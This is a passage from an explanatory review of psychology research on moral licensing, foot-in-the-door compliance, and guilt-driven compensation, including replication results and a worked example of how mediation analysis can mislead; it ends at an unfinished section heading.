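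The researchers also added two conditions to test whether credentials carry over to another domain. Some participants who had seen a Black star answered the gender question, and some who had seen a female star answered the race question. On the credentials account, hiring a Black applicant should make it easier to favor a white police officer but no easier to favor a man.

The table gives the average preference in each group, converted to the 1-to-7 scale. It leaves out the 58 participants who preferred a woman or a Black applicant for the second job, because Xiao and colleagues argue that such a preference isn't simply the moral opposite of preferring a man or a white person.

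| Star applicant in the first task | Preference for a white police officer | Preference for a man in the cement job |
|---|---|---|
| White man (control) | 4.96 | 5.10 |
| Black man | 5.00 | 5.09 |
| White woman | 4.82 | 4.73 |

Hiring a Black applicant barely changed the preference for a white officer. With all participants included, as in the original analysis, the effect was d = 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.30. The interval excludes the original estimate of 0.44 but not an effect of 0.15. The gender version showed positive consistency, because participants who had seen a female star applicant favored men less than the control group did (d = −0.38, interval from −0.61 to −0.14). This interval excludes licensing of any size.

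Credentials from the other domain had no reliable effect either. Seeing a Black star left the preference for men almost unchanged, and seeing a female star slightly lowered the preference for a white officer, though chance could explain the difference. Since credentials from the same domain didn't produce licensing, we can't learn from this experiment whether a credential that does so in its own domain would also do so in another. Xiao and colleagues also hadn't planned the sample to be large enough for this comparison.

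They also tested whether people who worry about their reputation would hide questionable preferences unless they had a credential. Instead, participants who cared more about their reputation were somewhat more likely to favor a white officer, whether or not they had a credential. In the gender version, concern for reputation made no difference. But participants answered the reputation questions after the hiring tasks, so the tasks could have influenced their answers.

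Studies of elections show a similar contrast. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2009 paper by Effron, Cameron and Monin, in which people who had a chance to endorse Barack Obama were then more willing to favor a white job applicant. Giurge, Lin and Effron looked for a parallel effect in the 2020 Democratic primaries, but found no evidence that Democrats who endorsed a female candidate became more willing to favor men for a stereotypically masculine job. The later study wasn't a direct replication, because it replaced race with gender and took place in a different political climate.

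### Writing about one's good traits

In 2009 Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin moved licensing research from prejudice to generosity. They told participants that the study was about handwriting and had them copy nine words, which were all positive traits, all negative traits or all neutral. Participants then used the words in a short story about themselves. In one experiment they could then pledge money to charity. In another they imagined managing a factory whose competitors had all agreed to run pollution filters 60% of the time, and said how often they would run their own, knowing that this would cost the company money.

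People who wrote using positive trait words pledged less in one experiment and cooperated less in the other than people who wrote using neutral words. The effects were 0.62 and 0.59, which are large for a few minutes of writing. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, and both confidence intervals included zero (−0.11 to 1.35 and −0.12 to 1.30), so neither comparison with the neutral group established licensing.

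*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports experiments that followed these procedures closely. In the first, Blanken's team translated the original questionnaire into Dutch and gave it to 105 students in a laboratory, who could then pledge up to €10 or another amount. In the second, another 150 students did the writing task and answered the question about pollution filters. Neither experiment found a significant difference between any groups. In the third, 940 Americans answered both questions online, and again there was no licensing on either.

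The two Dutch experiments are less decisive than they may seem. The researchers planned for 95% power given the original results, but that figure appears to refer to the overall test across three groups. With 35 people per group, the comparison that matters here, positive against neutral, has about 74% power to detect an effect of 0.62 and about 25% power to detect one of 0.31. The online experiment had more than 300 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.31 almost every time. Blanken's team combined the three replications with the two originals and found an average licensing effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

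A more serious complaint is that many participants didn't do the writing task properly. In each experiment, between 44% and 56% wrote about somebody else or used the words in a negated form, for example by saying that they weren't particularly caring. Writing that one isn't caring is unlikely to produce a license. The results didn't change when the researchers analyzed only the people who had followed the instructions, but this analysis used smaller groups and could no longer rely on random assignment to make them comparable.

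Also in 2009, Karl Aquino and colleagues reported the opposite result with the same kind of writing task. People who wrote about themselves using moral trait words behaved better afterwards. Aquino's team treated the words as a reminder of moral identity, whereas Sachdeva and her coauthors thought the words made people feel moral enough already. Both ideas are reasonable, and a researcher couldn't predict from the task alone which would apply. In Conway and Peetz's experiments, thinking about abstract traits tended to produce consistency, and words like "compassionate" are abstract, which would favor Aquino's result. But participants also had to turn the words into a story, which may have made some of them think of particular deeds. The disagreement could also be due to chance, because the original groups in Sachdeva's experiments were small.

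### Buying green products

Mazar and Zhong (2010) reported a licensing effect from buying green products. Participants shopped in an online store that sold either mostly green or mostly conventional products. Those who bought from the green store were then less generous with money and more likely to cheat for it than those who bought from the conventional store.

This result matters for theory. The credentials account predicts no effect, because cheating is a blatant wrong and has little to do with buying eco-friendly products. If green shopping really makes people cheat, the likeliest explanation is moral credits.

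In 2019 Urban, Bahník and Kohlová published three attempts to replicate the effect on cheating. Xiao and colleagues describe some as conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure, and others as very close to the original. Green consumption did not make participants more likely to cheat in any of them. The same three researchers reported in 2021 that they also found no licensing when both the first and second acts concerned the environment. These failures weaken the evidence for credits in particular, because few other laboratory results involve a second act that is both unrelated to the first and blatantly wrong.

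### Remembering a good deed

In many licensing experiments, participants only recall behaving morally. If Conway and Peetz are right that concrete memories lead to licensing and abstract ones to consistency, the two effects could cancel out in an experiment that mixes both kinds of memory.

Rotella and Barclay reported in 2020 that they had failed to replicate either licensing or moral cleansing in an online experiment. The random-sample project described below later included their work and repeated two of its tests. Both repeats showed consistency in charitable giving, with people who began with a good act giving more. This agrees with half of what Conway and Peetz found but doesn't test their explanation. Testing it would require varying how abstractly people remember their deeds and including a neutral comparison group.

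### A random sample of licensing experiments

Researchers usually choose a study to replicate because it is famous or because they doubt it, so a string of failed replications may be weak evidence about less conspicuous studies. Kristin Donnelly and her colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing studies at random. They started with 224 articles that were included in a 2015 meta-analysis of licensing or a 2016 review, or that cited the meta-analysis. Two people screened each article for experiments that tried to induce licensing and could be run online. About 110 experiments from 53 papers qualified.

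Twenty-two doctoral students in a seminar on open science each replicated one experiment, and a second student checked the survey and the analysis. They registered their methods and analyses in advance, asked the original researchers for any materials that weren't public, and recruited 2.5 times as many participants as the original study had. In some experiments, the original researchers had predicted licensing in one condition and something else in another. The team counted these conditions separately, which gave 25 findings.

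Donnelly and colleagues presented these results in 2024:

| Result | Original findings | Repeated findings |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% consists of two findings, one of them only marginally significant. The other, which was clearly significant, came from a study of dishonest income reporting by people who had earned money through a platform with a social purpose. The five consistency findings concerned environmental behavior and charitable giving, and two of them were the replications of Rotella and Barclay's work. The effect was smaller than in the original in 80% of the replications, though it was in the same direction in 64%.

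Donnelly and colleagues classified five of the 25 findings as successful replications, but three of these were null results in both the original study and the replication. Only one of the five was a licensing effect that appeared both times.

If none of the 25 effects were real, chance would produce about one significant result, equally likely to point in either direction. The one clear licensing effect is therefore close to what chance would produce. The five consistency effects are many more than that, although the two from Rotella and Barclay's paper aren't fully independent.

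A rough calculation suggests that these situations do not all produce a small licensing effect, even allowing for replications too small to detect one reliably. Xiao and colleagues cite an average of about 130 participants per effect in the licensing literature. If the original studies were typical, the replications would have had about 160 people per group and about 27% power to detect an effect of 0.15. If every finding reflected a true licensing effect of that size, about seven of the 25 should have been significant, but only one or two were. The calculation is rough because sample sizes varied and some of the original studies hadn't reported licensing.

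The project also has weaknesses. It excluded any experiment that couldn't run online, which is a serious restriction if licensing depends on being watched. The team also removed one study from the totals because its statements about race seemed to have changed meaning since 2011, and repeated another, whose scenario was about holiday gifts, because the first attempt took place at the wrong time of year.

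The experiments also differ so much that "licensing" may not be a single phenomenon. The first acts included praying before a donation, endorsing Obama and recalling having helped others without being asked. The second acts ranged from underreporting income to choosing a luxury product. Some designs compared people who wrote about helping others with people who wrote about hurting others, with no neutral group. Donnelly and colleagues recommend establishing one reliable demonstration before generalizing to new situations, which seems sensible after more than twenty years of work.

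### Why the replications found so little

The data from Xiao and colleagues don't support one possible defense of licensing, that Americans have become less prejudiced since 2001 and so may have fewer prejudiced preferences for a credential to release. Without a credential, their participants rated the cement job further toward men than the Princeton participants did (5.06 versus roughly 4.5), and the police job further toward white people (4.59 versus roughly 4.2). People online may have felt freer to state such preferences and so had less need of a license. But participants also rated these preferences as prejudiced when asked directly, so the preferences hadn't become socially harmless.

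One reviewer of the replication suggested that students in 2001 felt they were choosing the star applicant despite her gender, whereas participants in 2023 felt they were choosing her because of it. Since preferential hiring is controversial, the later participants may have wanted to show that gender made no difference to them, and so moved toward the neutral answer on the second task. This could explain why the effect reversed in the gender version while the race version had no effect. Participants agreed much more strongly that Black people can do any job as well as white people than that women can do any job as well as men, so choosing a Black applicant may have seemed unremarkable. This explanation came only after the results were known, and Xiao and colleagues had no data that could test it.

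Changing attitudes to race and gender also can't explain the other failed replications. It is hard to see why they would stop people from giving less to charity after calling themselves generous, or from cheating after buying green products.

A broader explanation is that the manipulations were weak. Typing in the name of the best applicant may not make anyone think about being free of prejudice. When Xiao and colleagues asked about it afterwards, participants said that someone who hired the Black star was less likely to be racist than someone who hired one of the other applicants. But they may have seen the choice this way only because they were asked. The replications also used nearly the same tasks as the original studies, which makes this explanation hard to use in the originals' defense. Either choosing the star applicant can't create a credential, in which case the effect at Princeton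 was probably a false positive, or it once could, and what changed still needs to be explained.

The setting is a more plausible explanation for the failed replications. Rotella and colleagues argue that licensing occurs mainly when other people can observe the participant, and that this is why many online replications failed. Xiao and colleagues accept that their online experiment wasn't the ideal test. But the two Dutch laboratory experiments also found no effect, although participants at separate desks may not have felt watched. The students in Monin and Miller's first experiment showed an effect even though they answered anonymously. Neither explanation fits all of these results well unless researchers can say beforehand how much observation is enough for licensing to occur.

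The simpler explanation is that the first estimates were too large. Small samples and publication bias would explain why a much larger repeat of the first Princeton experiment found the same effect at about a third of its original size. They would also explain why replications failed in studies of prejudice, charity and green shopping, which have little in common apart from small early studies. They don't explain why people in the gender version of the hiring experiment became reliably less willing to favor men, or why consistency was more common than licensing in the random sample. Licensing doesn't explain these results either, though something other than chance may have caused them.

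Of the replies, the one about observation is the easiest to test. Rotella and colleagues estimate the effect among observed participants at about 0.5, even after correcting for publication bias. Detecting an effect that large among observed participants with 80% power would require only about 60 people per group, so an ordinary psychology department could run the experiment. Researchers would have to bring people into a laboratory, randomly assign them to a good or neutral first act, and randomly assign them to make the second choice either in front of an experimenter or alone. Showing that observation itself makes the difference would take more people, since that means comparing two effects.

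## Experiments in which helping once leads to helping again

Foot-in-the-door researchers were looking for consistency, while licensing researchers who found it usually were not. Isenberg and Brauer (2014), in *Commitment and Consistency*, call the small first favor a preparatory act, which can be almost anything relevant, such as signing a petition, reading an article or putting a sticker on a bumper. The control group gets only the later, larger request.

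Participants in this design perform a real first act and are compared with a neutral control group. But the second act is nearly always agreeing to a request, so a higher rate of agreement may mean that participants became kinder or only that they became easier to persuade.

### Soap and road signs

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first two experiments in *Compliance without Pressure* (1966). In one, a man telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes listing the household products, with freedom to look through the cupboards. Three days earlier, he had asked some of the women a few questions about soap. Others had agreed to answer questions that he then didn't ask, and a third group had only heard him describe his organization.

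In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked people to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. Two weeks earlier, a different researcher had asked some of them to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

| Larger request | What happened first | People | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household search | Nothing | 36 | 22% |
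| Household search | Heard about the organization | 36 | 28% |
| Household search | Agreed to answer questions | 36 | 33% |
| Household search | Answered questions | 36 | 53% |
| Lawn sign | Nothing | 24 | 17% |
| Lawn sign | Small sign, safe driving | 25 | 76% |
| Lawn sign | Petition, safe driving | 23 | 48% |
| Lawn sign | Small sign, keeping California beautiful | 21 | 48% |
| Lawn sign | Petition, keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47% |

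In the first experiment, hearing about the caller's organization barely helped, which suggests that familiarity with him explains little of the increase. Answering the questions (53%) seems to have mattered more than only agreeing to answer them (33%), but with 36 women in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. These people had signed a petition about one cause, and when a stranger asked them two weeks later to do something quite different for another, they agreed almost three times as often as the control group. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 58 percentage points), but the two groups whose first request shared only the cause or only the task with the lawn sign agreed at almost the same rate as this one.

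Signing a petition about litter and scenery made people more willing to help with road safety, which wouldn't be expected if they had learned only that they cared about California's landscape. Freedman and Fraser suggested a broader change, in which a person comes to see himself as someone who cooperates with good causes and agrees to strangers' requests. These are two different self-views. Somebody who thinks "I support good causes" should do more good in general, while somebody who thinks "I say yes when people ask" might also agree to something pointless.

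The percentages show how many people agreed. Freedman and Fraser never sent a search team or put up a lawn sign, so they couldn't tell how many of these people would have allowed it when the time came.

### When the effect weakens or reverses

By 1999 dozens of experiments had used the technique, with mixed results, and Jerry Burger reviewed them to find out when it works. He concluded that the procedure sets off several processes at once, some of which raise compliance and some of which lower it. It works best when people carry out the first favor rather than just agree to it, when the favor takes more than minimal effort, when somebody tells them they are helpful, and when the second request continues the first. The effect tends to shrink or reverse when people learn that few others agree, when they receive money for the first favor, or when the same person makes the second request right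 away.

Researchers can set most of these conditions deliberately, which lets them test an account that could otherwise fit almost any result. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied two of them. After people granted a small request, either the same person or someone new made a larger one, either immediately or two days later. Compared with a control group that heard only the larger request, people agreed less often when the same person asked again immediately and more often in the other three combinations.

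That reversal looks like licensing, since people who had just helped were less helpful than people who hadn't. But they may have resented being pushed, or felt that it was the requester's turn to give something. If moral credits were the cause, we would still have to explain why a different requester got a better answer at the same moment, when the good deed was just as recent. We could add to the credits account that the audience matters, but reactance, meaning resistance to pressure, already predicts the pattern.

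The result also makes it unlikely that commitment to the requester is the general explanation. People may find it awkward to refuse someone they have just agreed to help, so agreement should be highest when the same person makes both requests in quick succession. Chartrand and colleagues found the opposite. Freedman and Fraser's lawn sign experiment also counts against this explanation, because the second request came from a stranger. Commitment to the requester may still increase agreement when she returns after a pause, especially if the second favor continues the first.

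### Blood donation

In *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique: A Limiting Case*, Foss and Dempsey (1979) tested whether the technique increases blood donation, a more valuable kind of help than agreeing to answer questions. They concluded that it doesn't, although some later descriptions present the study as a success.

In the first of the three experiments, volunteers went to 76 dormitory rooms at a small rural university and asked whoever answered the door to put up a poster advertising a bloodmobile. The request to give blood followed immediately, three days later or five days later. A control group was asked only to give blood.

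The second experiment took place by telephone with 135 students at a large urban university. The first favor was to answer a few questions, put up a poster, or recruit four friends as donors. The third experiment repeated these three requests in person at the rural university.

| Experiment | Agreed to donate, after a first request | Agreed, control | Came to donate, after a first request | Came, control |
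|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 53% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 40% | 31% | 20% | 6% |

In the first experiment, when the same volunteer asked people to give blood right after they had agreed to display a poster, they agreed about as often as the control group (55%). The immediate second request didn't backfire as it did for Chartrand and colleagues, although this condition had only 20 people. Whether a student had donated before mattered far more than the experimental condition. Of those who promised to give blood, 14 of the 17 previous donors showed up, compared with 4 of the 19 who had never donated.

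The impression of success probably comes from the third experiment. Of the students who had first been willing to take a poster and whom Foss and Dempsey reached again, 31% came to donate, compared with 6% of the control group, a statistically significant difference (p < .02). When they included the students they couldn't reach again, the figures were 23% and 6%, and the difference just missed statistical significance.

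They doubted that this was a foot-in-the-door effect, because 47% of the poster group had donated before, compared with 37% of the control group. But across the third experiment, 24% of previous donors and 8% of other students came to donate, so the extra ten percentage points of previous donors should account for less than two points of the 25-point gap in turnout.

Chance is a better explanation. Foss and Dempsey compared nine groups with controls on two outcomes, which makes 18 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the technique had no effect, at least one result this strong would appear about one time in five. The poster request also had no such effect in the first two experiments, and in the third it didn't significantly increase the number of students who said they would donate.

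The other results don't rule out a modest benefit. With about 31 people in a group, an experiment has 80% power only if the true effect is about as large as a rise from 20% to just over 50%. Across all three experiments, 86 of 225 students (38%) agreed to donate after a first request, compared with 27 of 85 (32%) in the control groups. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a decrease of about 5 points to an increase of about 18. The study is good evidence against an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's, but it can't settle whether there is an effect of five or ten points. Foss and Dempsey acknowledged that a small effect was possible but argued that it would be of no practical use to a blood service, which would have to contact everyone twice to get a few more donors.

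They thought the second act demanded too much. A slightly altered self-concept might be enough to make someone answer more questions, but not to overcome a fear of giving blood. The successful field experiments they could cite did require less of participants. A 1974 study by Pliner and colleagues nearly doubled the number of people who gave to a cancer fund in a Toronto suburb, but the average gift was under a dollar and about half of residents gave without any first request. *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) describes a later experiment in which 1,008 people from email lists visited a humanitarian organization's website. Those first asked to sign a petition were more likely to comply with the donation request than those who went directly to it.

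### Does the first act have to cost something?

Foss and Dempsey suspected that the first favor might also have been too easy, since almost anyone would put up a poster for the Red Cross.

In *Paying to Be Nice*, Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) argued that a costly good act signals a prosocial identity, and that people then behave in line with that identity. An act that costs nothing is little evidence of who someone is, so consistency is less likely to follow and licensing may appear instead. They reported support for this from a laboratory experiment and a large field experiment. In the laboratory, participants later chose between telling another player the truth and telling a profitable lie, a choice that has little to do with giving to charity.

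*Paying to Be Nice* provides better evidence about self-perception than a comparison between helpers and nonhelpers, because both kinds of first act do good and only the cost differs. But other explanations remain possible. A person who has given up money may want the sacrifice to have been worthwhile, which is closer to the escalating commitment in Bénabou and Tirole's model than to learning something new about her character. And if participants can refuse a costly request more easily than a free one, those who accept the costly request will already be more generous than those who accept the free one.

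Foss and Dempsey's most demanding first request had little effect. Among students who had agreed to recruit four friends, 31% agreed to give blood in each experiment, compared with 20% and 31% of the controls. But most of these students had only promised to recruit friends, and the researchers didn't check whether they did. If people judge themselves by what they do, they may learn no more about themselves from agreeing to a large favor than from agreeing to a small one.

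### Changing and measuring the self-concept

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred the change in self-concept from people's behavior. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) tried to change self-concept and measure it in the same experiment. They asked people to sign a petition about homelessness and paid some of them $1. The paid signers then rated themselves as less altruistic than the unpaid signers, and two days later fewer of them agreed to work on a canned food drive. Burger and Caldwell told another group of signers that they were helpful people, which raised both their self-ratings and their willingness to help.

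Bem's theory predicts the payment result, because people who were paid a dollar had an explanation for signing other than compassion. A dollar was too little to explain a lie in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, but it was evidently enough to help explain signing a petition, which takes a few seconds and which people may have wanted to sign anyway.

But payment may also turn a favor into a transaction, making a later request for unpaid work look like a worse offer. Telling someone she is helpful gives her a reputation to live up to, and it is pleasant to hear. These side effects are different, so it would be a coincidence if both produced the same results as a change in self-concept. Burger and Caldwell's result is therefore fairly good evidence that self-perception can contribute to later helping. It is less clear whether self-perception normally does so when nobody is paying or praising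 the participants.

Gorassini and Olson had raised that doubt in *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?* (1995). After a first request, they measured how helpful people considered themselves, and found that changes in this rating did not reliably lead to more agreement with a second request. In Bem's account, people infer what they are like from what they do, and then act on that inference. The participants seem to have made the inference without reliably acting on it.

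One possible reason is that people differ in how much they rely on their beliefs about themselves. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter urging the president to help the homeless, and telephoned a few days later to ask for help with a food drive. The usual effect appeared among students with high self-concept clarity, meaning a definite and stable idea of who they were.

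This finding fits poorly with the identity-investment model described earlier, in which people who are unsure of their values have the most to learn from one good act. The two don't quite contradict each other, because someone can have a clear view of herself in general and still not know how much she cares about homelessness. But the finding suggests that people may need a fairly settled self-concept to learn about themselves from an act.

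Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel published a better measure, the Moral Self-Image Scale, in 2015. For each of its nine items, people compare themselves with the person they want to be on a trait such as caring, fairness or honesty. Because the comparison is with a personal ideal, the scale can measure the feeling of having done enough, or of falling short, that the moral credits account describes. Jordan and her coauthors found that people's scores changed when they recalled their own moral or immoral conduct. This supports the link from acts to self-image, but not the link from self-image to later behavior.

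Ellen van der Werff, Linda Steg and Kees Keizer measured a narrower self-view, environmental self-identity, with statements such as "I am the type of person who acts environmentally-friendly". In their experiments from 2013 and 2014, people who were reminded of their own past environmental behavior saw themselves as greener, particularly when the behavior was difficult, unusual or varied enough to be informative about them. People with a stronger environmental identity also had greener preferences and intentions. These findings are consistent with the view of Gneezy and colleagues that the informative acts are the ones most people wouldn't perform. But the outcomes were mostly questionnaire answers, and a person who has just described herself as green may want her next answer to match.

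### Why a correlation does not establish the link

Researchers often test for a link of this kind with mediation analysis. They randomly assign a first act, measure self-concept and then measure later behavior. They estimate how much the first act raises self-concept (a) and how much later behavior increases with each point of self-concept among people who had the same first act (b). The product, a × b, is meant to be the part of the first act's effect on later behavior that passes through self-concept.

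Random assignment protects the estimated effect of the first act on self-concept (a) from confounding, but not the estimated effect of self-concept on later helping (b), because participants weren't randomly assigned a self-concept. People who have always been generous will probably rate themselves as more caring and also give more later, even if the rating doesn't affect their giving.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can mislead. Let X be 1 for people who sign a petition and 0 for the control group. Let U be the generosity that each person brings to the experiment, and let e₁ and e₂ be unrelated random influences. U, e₁ and e₂ each have a variance of 1. Self-concept, M, and later helping, Y, then follow two equations:

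M = 0.4X + U + e₁

Y = 0.2X + U + e₂

M doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so the self-concept has no effect on helping. Signing increases helping by 0.2 in some other way, perhaps by reminding people that the cause exists. But generous people have high values of both M and Y, so a regression that compares people within each group will give

b = Var(U) / [Var(U) + Var(e₁)] = 1 / 2

The estimated indirect effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the whole effect of signing. A researcher would report that the self-concept explained all of the foot-in-the-door effect, although it explained none of it. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make her more confident in the result.

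Measuring self-concept before the experiment as well would let the analysis adjust for some of the differences in U. Participants who rate themselves after the second request may base the rating on how they answered it, but having them do so before the request may draw attention to their character and create an effect that wouldn't otherwise have occurred.

The estimate of b can also be too small, because a few ratings of helpfulness measure a person's self-concept imperfectly and random error in M lowers b. Gorassini and Olson's null result therefore doesn't settle whether self-perception matters, and neither would a strong correlation. Experiments that change the self-concept by several methods, as Burger and Caldwell did with payment and praise, are more persuasive.

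### Free choice and the dissonance replication

Under both self-perception theory and dissonance theory, a freely chosen act should change people more than an instructed one. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) repeated the classic test of this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Experimenters asked some participants to write an essay supporting a policy they opposed, stressing that the choice was theirs. They instructed others to write the same kind of essay, and a third group chose to write about something neutral.

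People who chose to argue against their own view ended up no more favorable to the policy than people who were told to. Writing the essay did seem to affect attitudes, which were more favorable than after the neutral essay. Perhaps people persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, which would work whether or not they had a choice.

The choice manipulation may have been too weak, because a student who agrees to take part in a psychology experiment might feel fairly free even when following instructions. But much of the evidence for dissonance came from this procedure, so the same objection would apply to the older results. The replication measured attitudes, not behavior, and it doesn't directly contradict Burger and Caldwell's finding about payment. It does weaken the general argument that people discount an act whenever they had little choice about it. Researchers who want to explain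 foot-in-the-door effects that way need to show the discounting in their own experiments.

### A norm of helping, or a habit of saying yes

A first request might work by reminding people that they ought to help. Kilbourne and Kilbourne (1984), in *Norms of Social Conduct and the Foot-in-the-Door*, looked for such norms in the reasons people gave for their decisions. They randomly assigned 155 people to four conditions. The small request was to wear a button against littering, and the large one was to post a sign with the same slogan. The kinds of excuses and justifications people offered depended on what the researchers had asked and whether they had complied. This fits the idea that a first request changes which norms seem relevant. But people often make a decision for some other reason and then explain it in terms of social norms.

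A better test is to make a first request that invokes the same norm but that people will refuse. Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, did this by telephone. They asked 30 people to answer eight questions, which almost anyone would do, and another 32 to answer fifty, which almost nobody would. A different organization then asked both groups to answer thirty questions. Those who had granted the small request agreed more often than a control group, and those who had refused the large one agreed less often.

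Self-perception explains both results, because one group had seen itself help and the other had seen itself refuse. If being asked were enough to remind people of a duty to help, both first requests should have increased agreement. A simpler possibility is that the first group learned that telephone surveys are painless, while the second came to expect long ones.

The remaining alternative explanation is that people who have said yes once may find it easier to say yes again, without thinking that they are more caring or more moral. This could explain the results of nearly every experiment described here, including Freedman and Fraser's lawn sign study, because they measured whether people agreed to a request. An experiment by Seth Uranowitz, published in 1975, avoids this problem by measuring help that nobody asked for. A man asked shoppers to watch his bags while he looked for either a lost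 wallet or a single lost dollar. A little later, another person walked past and dropped a package. Shoppers who had watched the bags while the man looked for a dollar were more likely to point out the package than those who had watched them while he looked for a wallet.

Since nobody made a second request, a habit of agreeing to requests can't explain the difference. Commitment to the requester can't explain it either, because a different person dropped the package. Both groups of shoppers had also done the same favor, so a reminder to be helpful should have affected them equally. Almost anyone would help a man who had lost his wallet, but shoppers who watched a stranger's groceries because he had lost a dollar had more reason to conclude that they were helpful people. The study is old and small, and it didn't measure what the shoppers thought of themselves. A larger replication that did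 would be more useful than another experiment on whether people agree to take a survey.

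## Experiments that begin with a wrong act

Foot-in-the-door researchers can simply ask people to do something good, but it would be unethical to have participants do serious harm, so experiments that begin with a wrong act use wrongs that are fake, small or long past. Some lead participants to believe they are hurting someone, some offer a chance to lie for money, and many ask people to remember something they did wrong.

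People behaved somewhat better after a single wrong act in the best-known experiments, but in experiments that gave them dozens of chances to lie, their lies often grew. These findings are compatible because a long series of lies is a different test from one act followed by another.

### Helping after causing harm

In 1969, Merrill Carlsmith and Alan Gross asked participants to play the teacher in what seemed to be a study of learning. Some believed they gave the learner an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, while others only sounded a buzzer. The learner, who was working with the researchers and received no shocks, later asked participants to help make phone calls for a campaign to protect California's redwoods. Those who thought they had shocked him agreed more often than those who had sounded the buzzer.

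In a second experiment, Carlsmith and Gross tested whether participants had helped because they pitied the learner. People who only watched the shocks were no more helpful than the control group. Those who gave the shocks were more helpful even when someone other than the learner asked, so a wish to repay him doesn't fully explain the effect either, and guilt is the more likely cause.

The buzzer group did nothing wrong and nothing especially good, so the difference reflects compensation rather than licensing. But Carlsmith and Gross measured whether people agreed to a request, as foot-in-the-door researchers do, and people who feel guilty may just find it harder to refuse.

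The participants were also following a scientist's instructions, so according to self-perception theory, they should have learned little about their own character from shocking someone. They helped more anyway, which suggests that guilt can change behavior without people first concluding that they are bad.

### Remembering one's own wrongs

Jennifer Jordan, Elizabeth Mullen and Keith Murnighan published three studies of moral memories in 2011. People who recalled their own immoral behavior reported taking part in more moral activities, stated stronger intentions to help others and cheated less than people who recalled their own moral behavior.

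All three results are differences between people who recalled a good deed and people who recalled a bad one, so licensing after the good memory could explain them as well as compensation after the bad one. The study of intentions came closest to including a neutral control, since some participants recalled positive or negative experiences unrelated to morality. These memories didn't produce the same difference, so mood is an unlikely explanation. In the cheating study, recalling other people's moral or immoral behavior had no such effect either. That suggests the memory has to be about oneself, but it doesn't show whether remembering a bad deed reduced cheating or remembering a good one increased it.

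The replications with neutral groups described earlier, by Blanken's team and by Rotella and Barclay, found little or no compensation.

Remembering a wrong also differs from committing one. By the time of the experiment, a participant may have apologized or decided that the incident wasn't her fault. She also chooses which incident to write about and may choose a mild one. If she then behaves well, she may be trying to improve the impression she has just given the researcher.

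### Guilt that fades

Madarász, Gneezy and Imas (2012), in *Conscience accounting*, avoided the problems of memory by having people choose between acting ethically and unethically during the experiment, then decide whether to donate to charity. Those who acted unethically were more likely to donate than those who acted ethically.

Participants decided for themselves whether to behave unethically, so the two groups weren't randomly assigned. If dishonest people are usually less generous, the comparison understates compensation. But if the unethical choice paid better, the people who made it also had more money to give away.

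The timing of the donation provides better evidence. Participants were more likely to donate when the opportunity came soon after the unethical choice than when it came later. If they didn't know about the delay when they chose, it can't have affected who behaved unethically, so differences in character are a less likely explanation. Madarász and colleagues explain the result with a model in which breaking a norm causes guilt that fades with time.

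As an example with invented numbers, suppose a $2 donation gives everyone $1 worth of pleasure, so nobody donates without another reason. A woman who has just lied also feels guilt as unpleasant as losing $4, and donating would remove it. Her guilt halves every ten minutes.

| Minutes since the lie | Guilt that remains | Total benefit of donating | Donates $2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $5.00 | Yes |
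| 10 | $2.00 | $3.00 | Yes |
| 30 | $0.50 | $1.50 | No |

After half an hour, a participant who lied behaves like one who didn't. The simple version of the moral credits account doesn't predict this, because a moral debt should last until she repays it. A lasting change in her self-concept wouldn't produce this result either, unless she stopped thinking about what she did. The effect of delay therefore fits a passing emotion better than a new self-concept.

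People may also consider the chance to make amends before they do wrong. In the version published in 2014, *Conscience Accounting*, participants who knew they would be able to donate behaved less ethically than those who didn't. The invented numbers can produce the same result. If the lie earns $3 and the woman has no way to relieve her guilt, she loses $1 overall, so she tells the truth. If she can donate immediately, she gains $3 from the lie, spends $2 on the donation and gets $1 worth of pleasure from it, so she lies and comes out $2 ahead.

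In that case the donation isn't evidence that she has become more generous. It resembles strategically collecting moral credentials, except that the good deed comes second. Compensation can therefore do harm, because she might not have lied without the chance to donate, and the person she lied to loses even though the charity gains.

### Washing

If guilt drives compensation, anything that relieves guilt should reduce compensation, even if it helps no one. Zhong and Liljenquist claimed in 2006 that washing has this effect. In one experiment, 45 people recalled something unethical they had done, and some of them then cleaned their hands with an antiseptic wipe. When asked to help a graduate student without pay, 41% of those who had cleaned their hands agreed, compared with 74% of those who hadn't.

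This would be useful evidence, because wiping your hands neither repairs any harm nor shows that you are a good person. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 60 percentage points. Also, everyone in the experiment had recalled a bad deed, so it couldn't show whether the people who didn't wash were more helpful than usual.

Later researchers had trouble repeating the findings. Fayard and colleagues reported in 2009 that cleaning one's hands didn't reduce helping in their larger experiment. Zhong and Liljenquist had also found that people wanted cleaning products more after copying out a story about an unethical act. Earp and colleagues repeated that experiment in three countries and reported in 2014 that the story made no reliable difference. Guilt could still lead people to make amends, even if washing does nothing to relieve it.

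### Lies that grow with repetition

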